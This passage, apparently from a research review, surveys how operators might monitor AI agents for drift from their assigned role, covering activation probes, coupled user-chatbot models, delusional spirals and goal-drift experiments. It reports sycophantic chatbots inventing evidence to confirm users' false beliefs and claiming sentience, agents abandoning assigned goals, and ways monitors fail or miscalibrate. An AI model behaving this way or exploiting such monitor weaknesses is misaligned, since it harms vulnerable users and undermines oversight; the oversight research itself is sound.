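Researchers were reading drift from activations before either method existed. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, studied task drift, in which a model abandons the user's request because a document it is reading contains other instructions. They recorded the last token's activation after the user's request alone, and again after the request and the document, and gave the difference to a linear probe:

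Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

On six models, the probe's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was at least 0.99 at its best layer. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen document with planted instructions scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The probe detected jailbreaks and malicious instructions even though its training data contained no attacks. On a harder private dataset, the AUC fell to 0.934, and retraining raised it to 0.989.

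The result is less relevant to role drift than the name suggests. In a related test based on distances between activations, Abdelnabi and colleagues got similar readings whether or not the model obeyed the planted instruction. Their method therefore detects whether the model has registered an instruction in the incoming text, not whether its behaviour has changed. The subtraction is still worth using because it compares each conversation with its own starting point instead of an average over other conversations.

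### Larger and newer models

*The Assistant Axis* tested three models that were already well behind the frontier when the paper appeared in January 2026, and it ran Qwen with reasoning mode off. Later work shows that activations can still be read in much larger models, but it mostly reads them for purposes other than detecting role drift.

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones. Averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text, so one of their designs keeps only the highest-scoring token for each learned pattern. Drift from a role happens in long conversations, so a monitor calibrated on short ones could miss it.

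In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read activations at every token in Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. When they set the alarm to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work. A monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. The probe was trained on over a million labelled passages, which may explain part of the gap.

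Anthropic has found activation patterns for 171 emotion concepts, such as "afraid" and "proud", inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, so character-related directions evidently exist in a recent commercial model too. None of these studies repeats the 15-turn conversations on a frontier model, so it is unknown whether such models drift along an Assistant Axis in the same way.

### From readings to a dynamic model

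A projection at each turn is an observation. It gives the agent's position now, but no rule for where the agent will be next. To get one, an analyst could fit the earlier linear state-space model, with the projection as the observation and an extra term for the user's message:

zₜ = z* + φ(zₜ₋₁ − z*) + βuₜ + wₜ

The term uₜ scores the incoming message, for instance for emotional distress, and β is the effect of that score. Suppose the resting level z* is 0 and the state has just dropped to −10. With no further push, the expected state two turns later is −6.4 if the persistence φ is 0.8, and 0 if φ is 0. The current reading is −10 in both cases, but an operator would want to step in early only in the first.

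*The Assistant Axis* reports no such fit. A fit would need the separate series from each conversation, since averaging across conversations removes most of the information about φ. With at most 15 points per series, the estimates would tend to be too low, as in the regressions of Dongre and colleagues.

Filtering might add less here than it does with a judge. If the standard deviation of the measurement errors in the earlier Kalman example were 1 instead of 6, the gain would be 0.91 instead of 0.31, and the filtered estimate would hardly differ from the latest reading. A dynamic model would then be useful mainly for forecasting and for separating the user's influence from the agent's own persistence.

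Like judges, projections can repeat the same error. For example, a sympathetic reply to a grieving user might always score as less Assistant-like, even when the role requires such a reply.

Two existing models do have dynamics. Harrasse and colleagues fitted a switching model to activations, and it follows stages of reasoning within an answer. The probe built by Alfano and colleagues is a small recurrent network, which carries a state from token to token so that its score reflects earlier messages. But the probe is trained to predict harm labels, so its state need not describe how the language model's role changes.

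### Objections

The most basic difficulty for operators is that the Assistant Axis measures distance from the provider's default, and an operator's role may lie somewhere else. An agent playing an anxious accountant ought to be some way from the Assistant, and capping could pull it out of character. In the hotel booking, the customer's agent drifted by offering further assistance, which is typical Assistant behaviour, so its score on the axis might well have improved. The same method could produce an axis for the operator's own role, by subtracting the average activations across other roles from the agent's activations in that role, but none of these studies has tested one as a monitor.

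A harmful role can also lie close to the default. For example, a polite financial adviser who steers clients into bad investments would share most of the Assistant's manner. Together, the role components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat, and the axis is a single direction among them. Lu and colleagues add that some of the Assistant's character may be encoded nonlinearly, or in the weights rather than the activations.

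The meaning of a direction may change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from false ones. After they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness, the probe's scores reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", so that answers it had scored as factual now scored as false. Its scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped depending on which side was speaking. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so it may be stronger in the larger models that companies deploy.

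*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a similar case. A direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers responds to creative writing when the model is the default Assistant, and to writing a phishing email when it is playing an evil character. Both directions seem to depend on the role, so a direction for the role itself might be more stable. This is untested so far, because Lampinen and colleagues tested factuality and ethics, not the Assistant Axis. If the axis does shift, a fixed observation model will give wrong estimates for the later turns.

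Most operators of closed models can't read activations because they only exchange text with the provider. They depend on the provider to run the monitor or release its readings. An operator could instead feed the transcript to an open model and read that model's activations. These would show how the open model represents the conversation, not how the agent does, so the open model would be another outside judge.

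Finally, directions may change with each version of a model, though there is some evidence that they persist. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors within the first 0.22% of one model's initial training, and they still largely worked for steering after later training. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, leaves open whether its map of traits carries over to other models or survives fine-tuning.

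A single version of a model can need separate calibrations for different languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili, while two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.97. The default Assistant fell below the English capping threshold in all 30 other languages. A monitor using that threshold would flag an agent speaking Swahili as drifted from the start of the conversation.

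Rebuilding the axis takes little work. Using 30 roles and 50 questions, Yoo and colleagues built an axis that closely matched the published English one, with a similarity of 0.96. Validation takes more, because each new axis and threshold needs fresh conversations in which someone has marked where the agent left its role.

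## Models in which both speakers have changing states

In real conversations, each speaker affects the other, but in the models so far, the user's messages can affect the agent while the agent's replies never affect the user. When Lu and colleagues replayed conversations to test activation capping, the capped model answered messages that a simulated user had written to the uncapped model. A user who received the capped model's more careful replies from the start might have written quite different messages.

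A monitor that tracks only the agent can wrongly attribute the user's influence to persistence in the agent's own state. It can also miss a conversation that is getting worse because the user is changing while the agent behaves as it always has.

### A coupled model

The coupled model gives the user a hidden state sₜ alongside the agent's state zₜ. At each turn the user writes uₜ and the agent replies with xₜ:

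user's state: p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁)

user's message: p(uₜ | sₜ)

agent's state: p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, uₜ)

agent's reply: p(xₜ | zₜ)

Each message is an observation of its writer's state and an input to the other speaker's next state. If the monitor has the full text, it can run a separate filter for each speaker, with the other speaker's messages as inputs. Forecasting is harder because future messages are unknown, so the two states have to be predicted together.

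A linear example shows how much this can matter. Let zₜ and sₜ be each speaker's departure from a resting level, and suppose that each message expresses its writer's state exactly:

zₜ₊₁ = 0.8zₜ + 0.3sₜ

sₜ₊₁ = 0.3zₜ + 0.8sₜ

Without the cross-influence of 0.3, each departure would shrink by 20% per turn. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows what happens with it:

zₜ₊₁ + sₜ₊₁ = 1.1(zₜ + sₜ)

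zₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁ = 0.5(zₜ − sₜ)

The difference between the speakers halves each turn, but their shared departure grows by 10%. If the agent slips by 1 and the user starts at rest, the states are:

| Turn | Agent without coupling | Agent with coupling | User with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
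| 20 | 0.01 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

For three turns, the coupled agent seems to be returning to its role, so a short test would miss the later growth in drift. A test with scripted user messages would miss it at any length, because a script removes the agent's influence on the user.

In general, let a and d be the speakers' own persistences, both between 0 and 1, and let b and c be the cross-influences. If b and c have the same sign, the pair is stable only when

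bc < (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here bc is 0.09 and the right-hand side is 0.04. Lowering the user's influence on the agent to 0.1 reduces bc to 0.03, which makes the pair stable, but a shared departure then takes about 26 turns to halve, compared with 3 for either speaker alone. A monitor that ignored the user would estimate the agent's persistence at up to 0.97, when the true value is 0.8.

Real departures can't grow forever, so an unstable pair would more likely settle at some extreme, perhaps like the attractor states that two copies of a model reach.

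According to the psychological theory of complementarity, warmth tends to evoke warmth and dominance tends to evoke submission, so the cross-influence should be positive for warmth and negative for dominance. *LLM-Based Agent Simulations for Modeling Individual Differences in Social Interactions (LASSI)* includes this tendency in a Markov model of simulated speakers. Each speaker is described by agency (roughly, dominance) and communion (warmth), divided into a finite set of states. The model updates the probability of each state from the previous probabilities, the partner's behaviour, the speaker's usual manner and how strongly the speaker reacts to particular behaviour.

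In the linear example, complementarity makes both cross-influences positive for warmth and both negative for dominance. Their product is positive in each case, so a change in warmth or dominance can reinforce itself and keep growing. Two speakers may grow ever warmer or colder together, or one may become more dominant as the other gives in. An agent that plays a tough negotiator could therefore leave its role simply because the customer is forceful. LASSI's designers write these rules into the agents, as with the virtual patient described earlier, so its simulations show what the theory implies, not how language models behave without those rules.

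### Tracking a hidden user

Research systems for telephone booking in the 2000s often misheard callers, so some treated what the caller wanted as a hidden state and kept a probability distribution over it. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a reward to a hidden-state model and lets the transition probabilities depend on the system's last action. The system updates its belief about the user by filtering, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose the system is 60% sure that a caller said "Boston" and 40% sure of "Austin". The reward is 5 for a correct booking, −10 for a wrong one and −1 for asking a question. Booking Boston at once has an expected reward of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. Asking first yields 5 − 1 = 4 if the answer is clear, so the system asks.

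*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses the same framework for users who change their minds. The hidden state is the task the user has in mind, which changes when the user reveals a detail, revises one or switches to something else.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, apply it to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change a habit such as smoking. The hidden state is the client's readiness. In precontemplation the client sees no need to change, in contemplation they weigh it up, and in preparation they have begun to plan. The system, PUMA, models how each counselling action moves the client between stages and how each stage shows in what the client writes. It chooses the action a with the lowest

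G(a) = E[uncertainty about the client after the next message] + E[−log p_pref(next message)]

where p_pref gives high probability to the messages that the counsellor hopes to see. An unsure system therefore tends to ask questions, and a confident one tries to move the client forward. Prompted language models carry out most of these steps, so the equations describe the design more than the arithmetic.

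The test used 38 client profiles from *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025), which took them from AnnoMI, a collection of transcribed counselling videos. The stage labels need some care because they probably come from GPT-4, which *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) used to label client states in AnnoMI. According to that paper, the people in the videos are actors. Yang and colleagues kept only clients whom the counsellor had successfully motivated, which makes progress easier to predict.

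Luo and colleagues measured the share of turns on which predictions matched the label. Over 427 turns, PUMA identified the current stage 68.9% of the time and the next one 71.7% of the time. A model simply given the conversation in a long prompt identified the current stage 66.7% of the time, so PUMA was right on about nine more turns. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline for predicting the next stage, which is to guess that it will be the same as the current one.

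The method did better on the full AnnoMI collection, where the hidden state was whether the client was leaning towards change, against it or neither. According to *PhilHumans* (2024), professional therapists assigned these labels. PUMA scored 63.9% for the current state and 53.2% for the next. The long prompt scored at most 60.2% and 43.0%, even with a model four times as large. These scores would be easier to judge alongside how often a constant guess of "neither" would be right.

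PUMA's effect on counselling is much less certain, because the clients were simulated. It brought 75.9% of them to the preparation stage, against 52.0% for the best rival using the same language model. Without its belief about the client, PUMA brought 62.1% to that stage. PUMA's two percentages fit a sample of 29 clients, which would make the difference between them four clients. The simulator moves clients forward when the counsellor mentions enough of the concerns in their profile. Its published rules never move them back a stage, so it can't produce the kind of spiral in the linear example. Luo and colleagues say that the results aren't evidence of clinical effectiveness.

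The states of simulated clients may also be unusually easy to infer. Yang and colleagues reported that their own counsellor, using GPT-4o, correctly inferred the state assigned to a simulated client 93% of the time. Luo and colleagues measured 50.4% for the same method with a smaller model on the labelled transcripts.

A partner's intentions can be hidden too. Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, had GPT-4o list three to five things that a partner might want and estimate how likely each new message was under each of them. The agent multiplied its old probabilities by these likelihoods and rescaled them to sum to 1. This is a filter without a transition model, so it assumes that the partner's intention stays fixed. The agent's confidence was

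C = 1 − H / log k

where k is the number of possible intentions and H is the entropy of their probabilities. With three intentions, C is 0 if all are equally likely and 0.42 if the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Low confidence led the agent to ask questions.

On 90 social scenarios, tracking raised the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 3.13 to 3.45. Telling the model its partner's true intention gave a score of 3.38, and Xia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can be useful. But the model was better at achieving its own goal when it was told the true intention, scoring 7.62 compared with 7.32 for tracking. On the 14 hardest scenarios, tracking barely changed the goal score. Some of the overall gain may come simply from GPT-4o advising a much weaker model, since the baseline received no such advice.

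These systems model only the user as having a changing state. They treat the agent as a controller that does what it decides to do, which an operator worried about role drift can't assume.

### Following and forecasting a user's response

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used linear probes to track persuasion turn by turn. They trained the probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it read about 100 synthetic dialogues per class. The model took no part in the conversations. Separate probes estimated whether the listener had been persuaded, the listener's personality, and whether the speaker was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

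The researchers then tested the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The persuasion probe was most accurate around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people usually made their decision. In dialogues between language models, both the decision and the peak in accuracy came in the last turn or two. Synthetic users may therefore mislead researchers about when influence happens.

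In one failed attempt to persuade a listener to donate, the probe's estimate fell sharply when the listener refused, then rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes. If a hidden-state model's transitions made a decision hard to reverse, a polite goodbye would hardly change the estimate. Few of the original conversations ended in refusal, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more for the test data. A probe could therefore partly be distinguishing human from machine writing, although that alone wouldn't explain why accuracy peaked in the middle.

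A probe estimates the present state, but planning requires predicting what will happen after each possible reply. *Interaction World Models*, an MIT Media Lab project page, gives the example of a crisis line, where reasoning with a caller may reduce confusion when resistance is low but backfire when it is high. One fixed coefficient therefore can't describe the effect of reasoning. The lab's model, Social-JEPA, predicts future states of the conversation as embeddings, without first generating the messages that would lead to them.

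To test Social-JEPA, the lab built LID-Bench, in which the true hidden states are known. The lab reports that Social-JEPA forecast these states 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurately as models that generate text, and over 1,000 times as fast. In the worst case, turning predictions into text destroyed all of the useful signal within five steps. However, the rival models had at most 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The known states are also presumably simulated, since nobody can look up a real caller's level of trust. The benchmark can therefore show that a method recovers the states its designers chose, but not that real callers have those states.

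### False beliefs that grow between user and chatbot

The most serious case to which a coupled model applies is a user developing a delusion while talking to a chatbot. A chatbot that confirms the delusion, or claims to be sentient, has usually also left the role its provider intended. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that the user and the chatbot amplify each other. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which shapes the chatbot's next reply.

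They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the chatbot and a user worried about being left out of a team lunch. Paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the user's next message with a coefficient of 0.374, and the coefficient in the other direction was 0.450. If these are used as the cross-influences in the linear example, their product is 0.17, and the pair would be unstable if each speaker's own persistence were above about 0.59. But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a worried employee may be far more suggestible than a person.

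Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who reasons by Bayes' rule and starts out undecided about a false claim. In each round, the user states an opinion drawn at random according to their current belief, and the bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, the bot reports whatever best supports that opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports a true piece of evidence at random.

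Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the user becomes 99% sure of the false claim once reports for it outnumber those against it by 12. With an impartial bot, this happens in fewer than 0.8% of conversations. When π is 1, it happens in half of conversations within 100 rounds. A bot that could select evidence but not invent it still caused more spirals than an impartial one.

This bot has no memory and flatters at the same rate in every round, so only the user's belief carries over. A monitor that tracked only the bot would detect no change while the user became deluded. In the linear example, this corresponds to an agent with a persistence of 0 and a user with a persistence of 1, where any positive feedback makes the pair unstable.

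This user wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial, so the phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title needs qualification. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who suspects flattery and estimates π during the conversation. Spirals still occurred more often than with an impartial bot for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but they must have been rare. A user who starts at even odds and understands how the bot works has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the values of π that the user considers possible.

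*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 real users. The users or their relatives had shared the logs and reported psychological harm. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. The study includes only users whose experience was reported as harmful, so it can't show how common delusional spirals are or how these conversations differ from harmless ones.

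Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a coupled model to what appear to be the same logs. A label marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. Every delusional message raised the log odds of later ones by the writer and by the other speaker, and these influences then decayed:

| Influence | Strength (log odds) | Half-life (messages by the affected speaker) |
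|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, and about 5% of it remained after two replies. The chatbot's influence on itself lasted longer and, on average, roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply. If this is right, a user who changes the subject may not immediately stop the chatbot's delusional replies.

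A model without the chatbot's influence on the user fitted significantly worse. The difference in log likelihood was 1,494 across 180,921 user messages, so including the chatbot's influence made each user label only about 0.8% more probable on average. Some of this improvement could come from the labelling. The judge saw the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

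Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one message can predict another without causing it. A topic that lasts for many turns, or a user's worsening illness, could produce the same pattern. An experiment that encouraged delusions in real users would be unethical, so this uncertainty will be hard to remove.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with folie à deux, a psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another, because a chatbot isn't psychotic. Dohnány and colleagues had already said that they use "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand. More importantly, the critique notes that nobody knows what most of the reported users were suffering from. The coupled models describe what people wrote and don't diagnose them.

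### What a monitor needs to know about the user

Inferring a user's state from a few messages is unreliable. Jaipersaud and colleagues found that no method was consistently best at inferring personality, and they doubt that a short conversation about a donation reveals whether someone is introverted. PUMA misidentified the client's stage on about three turns in ten, after using up to half of each session to learn about the client. A monitor that wrongly marked someone as delusional could lead an agent to treat an ordinary user as ill.

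Accurate estimates raise a different problem because they are sensitive personal information. Jaipersaud and colleagues warn that links between personality and persuasion could help someone target particular kinds of people. PUMA chooses replies based on how it expects them to change the user, a method that would be equally useful to sellers and counsellors.

A drift monitor needs to know how the latest message affects the agent, not what kind of person wrote it. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model to yes-or-no labels, which they plan to release without the text. An operator could score incoming messages in a similar way and delete the scores when the conversation ends. However, even temporary scores can be sensitive, and deleting them prevents the monitor from noticing a user who changes slowly over many conversations.

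An operator can also weaken the loop without estimating the user's state. In the linear example, reducing the user's influence on the agent from 0.3 to 0.1 made the pair stable whatever the user's starting state. However, the agent then responds less to what users tell it, which would be a serious fault in a counsellor.

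## Does the agent carry a state forward, or does the latest message decide?

The flattering bot that Chandra and colleagues simulated had no memory, yet its conversations got worse because the user's belief carried over from one turn to the next. The same might be true of real agents. If an agent's behavior depends only on the latest message, a long run of drift just means that the user kept sending messages that caused it.

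Carryover is the influence of earlier turns that remains for a fixed latest message. Let hₜ₋₁ be the conversation before the latest message uₜ, and let xₜ measure how well the reply fits the role. With the same system prompt throughout, there is no carryover if

p(xₜ | uₜ, hₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | uₜ)

In that case, a monitor that reads uₜ gains nothing from a tracked state when it classifies the reply. If the two sides differ, the earlier turns contain information that the message lacks, and a tracked state might capture it.

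### What a model keeps between turns

A standard language model keeps nothing between turns except the text and computations derived from it. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, examine where else a deployed assistant could store information. The weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The key-value cache, which saves intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process old text again, depends entirely on that text. When the model picks a word at random, it keeps only the word itself.

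Reasoning models write hidden notes before they reply. Many services discard these notes after each turn, but newer Claude models keep them by default. A monitor that reads only the visible messages would then miss part of what the agent reads next.

"State" here means a compact summary of the transcript. The agent always receives the earlier turns. The dispute is over whether they change its behaviour, and whether a single number or mode can represent thousands of words.

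### Secret choices

Guessing games show how little a model retains beyond the text. In *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. The researchers wrote each model's first reply, which said that it had thought of a number. They then asked whether the number was 1, 2 and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model had chosen a number and answered honestly, its "yes" rates for the ten numbers would add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, because they almost always said no.

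One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, which probably resembled a real choice only by coincidence, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0 when the range was 1 to 30. Because the first reply was scripted, reasoning models couldn't write a number in their hidden notes.

In a second game, the model was asked to imagine an object and then answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 173, most often after 20 to 40 questions. Huang and colleagues infer that the models were checking each answer against their earlier ones, which gets harder as the list grows, rather than keeping an object in mind.

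In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that a model with only the public transcript can't hold a fixed secret. Suppose two secret words both fit the game so far, and the next guess is a letter in only one of them. The transcript is the same whichever word is the secret, so the model's probability of each reply is also the same, and it can't be certain to reply correctly in both cases.

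Another test used copies of hangman games made after four turns. In one copy, the model had to reveal the word, and in the others it had to confirm or deny different candidates. Four open models gave consistent answers in only 2% to 12% of games. When software kept private notes for them, the best result was 100%.

Researchers can easily mistake a missing state for a changing one, as an experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* shows. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten options, then copied the dialogue after each turn and asked the model in the copy which option it had chosen. Most models changed their answer at least once in every dialogue, which the team interprets as drift in an internal goal.

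Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there was no goal that could drift. If the model has only replied "DONE", every run has the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run can contain its own secret choice. When Shkolnikov wrote a choice into the context, two open models assigned it about 99.9% probability, and the apparent drift almost disappeared. When a model picked an option at random and that pick was added to the history, later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

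A negotiating agent told to settle privately on a maximum price may therefore have no maximum unless it writes one down where it can read it later. Slips from its role, however, are already in the transcript for it to read. The 99% figure shows how strongly a model can follow its own earlier words, although repeating a stated choice is much easier than repeating a manner of speaking.

An agent can also behave as if it had a hidden state when it has none. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host for a game in which the player guesses a five-digit number. At each turn, the host randomly chose a number that fit its earlier answers and scored the guess against it, rather than picking one number at the start. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with a host that did pick a number at the start, and they could not have told the two hosts apart from the results.

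Real assistants are less consistent than that host. In November 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode contradicted itself by turn 7 in all five games it played. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but it then rejected that guess.

### What the latest message predicts

The main evidence against the agent carrying a state forward comes from *The Assistant Axis*. It used a regression on embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The R² was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position, but only 0.10 for the change from the previous reply. The paper concludes that the position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on where the model was before.

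They also point out that the user's message depends on the earlier conversation. If a chatbot has just described its inner life, the user will probably ask more about it, so the next message partly reflects the model's earlier position. Because the regression left out that position, it can't show whether including it would improve the prediction.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Measure the position zₜ and the message's score uₜ from their averages, scale both to a variance of 1, and suppose that

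zₜ = φzₜ₋₁ + βuₜ + wₜ

where wₜ is independent noise. Let c be the correlation between the message and the previous position. A regression on the message alone then gives

R² for position = (β + φc)²

R² for change = (β + φc − c)² / [2(1 − φ − βc)]

Two very different agents produce the same results:

| Agent | Persistence φ | Effect of message β | Correlation c | R² for position | R² for change |
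|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carryover | 0 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Carryover | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Both rows match the published figures. In the second row, half of any departure remains at the next turn, even if the message is the same. A low R² for the change is no evidence against persistence either, because the change also depends on the starting point. A regression on both the message and the previous position would distinguish these two agents, and the recorded conversations contain the data for it.

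### How pooling creates false persistence

By contrast, Simhi and colleagues found an average trace of 1.31 in their Markov chains, where 1 would mean the previous turn had no influence. But differences between conversations can raise the trace even without carryover.

Suppose that a researcher pools two kinds of conversation in equal numbers. A judge flags 10% of turns in the first kind and 90% in the second, and every turn is independent of the one before. Nine in ten flagged turns come from the second kind, so the chance that another flag follows a flag is

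0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By symmetry, an unflagged turn also has an 82% chance of being followed by another unflagged turn. The two probabilities sum to a trace of 1.64, which is higher than the published averages for refusal, even though no turn affects the next.

More generally, if the turns within each conversation are independent and m is the average flag rate,

trace − 1 = (variance of the flag rate between conversations) / [m(1 − m)]

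In the example, this is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. On SORRY-Bench, the models refused about 73% of requests. If refusal rates varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, that variation would account for the whole trace of 1.57. This much variation is plausible because each conversation consisted of similar questions.

Two simple checks can reveal fixed differences of this kind. The first is to compare turns that are further apart. In the pooled example, the chance of a flag ten turns after an earlier one is still 82%, whereas in a real Markov chain with the same trace it would have fallen to 51%. The second is to shuffle the recorded verdicts within each conversation, which leaves the trace of the pooled example almost unchanged but removes most of the effect of real carryover. Neither check can distinguish real carryover from the effect of a topic that lasts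 for several turns and then changes.

When Simhi and colleagues controlled for the questions themselves, little of the persistence remained, as described earlier, and even that may be an overestimate. Their check on Llama compared answers to the same questions. Each question had to appear at least once after each kind of behaviour, but not equally often, so a question that usually gets a refusal could still appear mostly after refusals.

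Their best evidence for carryover comes from questions that happened to appear in more than one conversation. Depending on the dataset, Llama gave both kinds of answer to between 9% and 33% of them, for example refusing in one conversation and complying in another. Llama always chose the most likely next word, so the earlier conversation, not chance, must have changed the answer. But this doesn't show that behaviour tends to repeat itself.

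### Keeping the message and changing the history

An experiment could settle the question for a particular agent. A researcher would collect some conversations in which the agent drifted and some in which it didn't, cut them all off at the same turn, and test each one with the same set of final messages, adding one message at a time. The agent would reply several times to every combination, and a judge would score the replies without seeing the history. If only the latest message matters, the scores for a given message should vary no more between histories than between repeated replies to the same history.

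The researcher could also give an agent that had kept to its role the transcript of one that hadn't. Replacing only the agent's own slips in that transcript, and keeping the partner's messages, would show whether the agent's words or the partner's affect what the agent does next. A transition model that takes the message as an input could then estimate φ without the confusion in the table above.

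A final comparison would test whether a compact state is enough by giving the agent the same message after two histories that have different wording but the same estimated state. The replies should be alike. If they aren't, the state leaves out something that affects behaviour.

Several recent studies have done parts of this. Temkit's yes-or-no experiment and the probes in *ContextEcho* both use the same questions after different conversation histories, so shifts in the answers count as carryover. Ding and colleagues also repeated part of their test without the sentence that introduced each question as a change of subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92 out of 3 for Assistant-like answers after a real coding session and 2.10 after filler.

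The gap was 3.0 points on one question and 0.1 on another. The effect of the history evidently depends on the message that follows it, so a single value of φ would not capture this difference.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested stock-trading agents that were instructed to maximise profit while messages from others urged them to cut emissions. On their own, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (without reasoning) continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal.

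This is strong evidence that a transcript can cause drift, because the newer models wrote none of it. But the evidence comes from a single transcript, and the models started with GPT-4o-mini's shares as well as its messages. The drift score was based on what an agent held, so an agent that did nothing would have scored badly. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares. When agents use tools, some of what persists is outside the conversation, so a monitor of the conversation might miss it.

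In a second experiment, Menon and colleagues kept the model's own history instead of using a foreign transcript, and changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Carryover therefore varies greatly between models, and a value of φ estimated for one may be useless for another.

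*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) also replaced the model partway through a web search task. After the software replaced the inherited history with a summary, most measures of behaviour moved back towards the new model's own habits. This suggests that the detailed text carried the earlier model's habits and the summary lost them. However, the summary was designed to continue the task, and one designed to record drift might preserve more.

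Other experiments find large effects of history that have little to do with roles. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 conversations with and without the earlier turns. A judge found that 44.7% of the answers differed enough to change what the user might do. Giving the model a summary of up to 160 words in place of the earlier turns reduced this to 30.8%. But a message such as "Which is better?" can't be understood without its context. The model also answered each message only once per condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

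*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured success on the final turn of 48 tasks for each of three models. In 34 cases a model succeeded only with a fresh prefix, and in 5 it succeeded only with the dialogue history, which included its own earlier replies. Earlier replies can clearly make a model fail a task, but failing a task doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has left its role.

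None of these experiments estimates φ for role drift. The coupled model by Mehta and colleagues comes closest because it takes the user's messages into account, but it uses recorded chats instead of controlled histories. An operator could run the crossed experiment on its own agent with only 1,000 replies, by pairing each of 20 histories with each of 10 final messages and collecting 5 replies to each combination.

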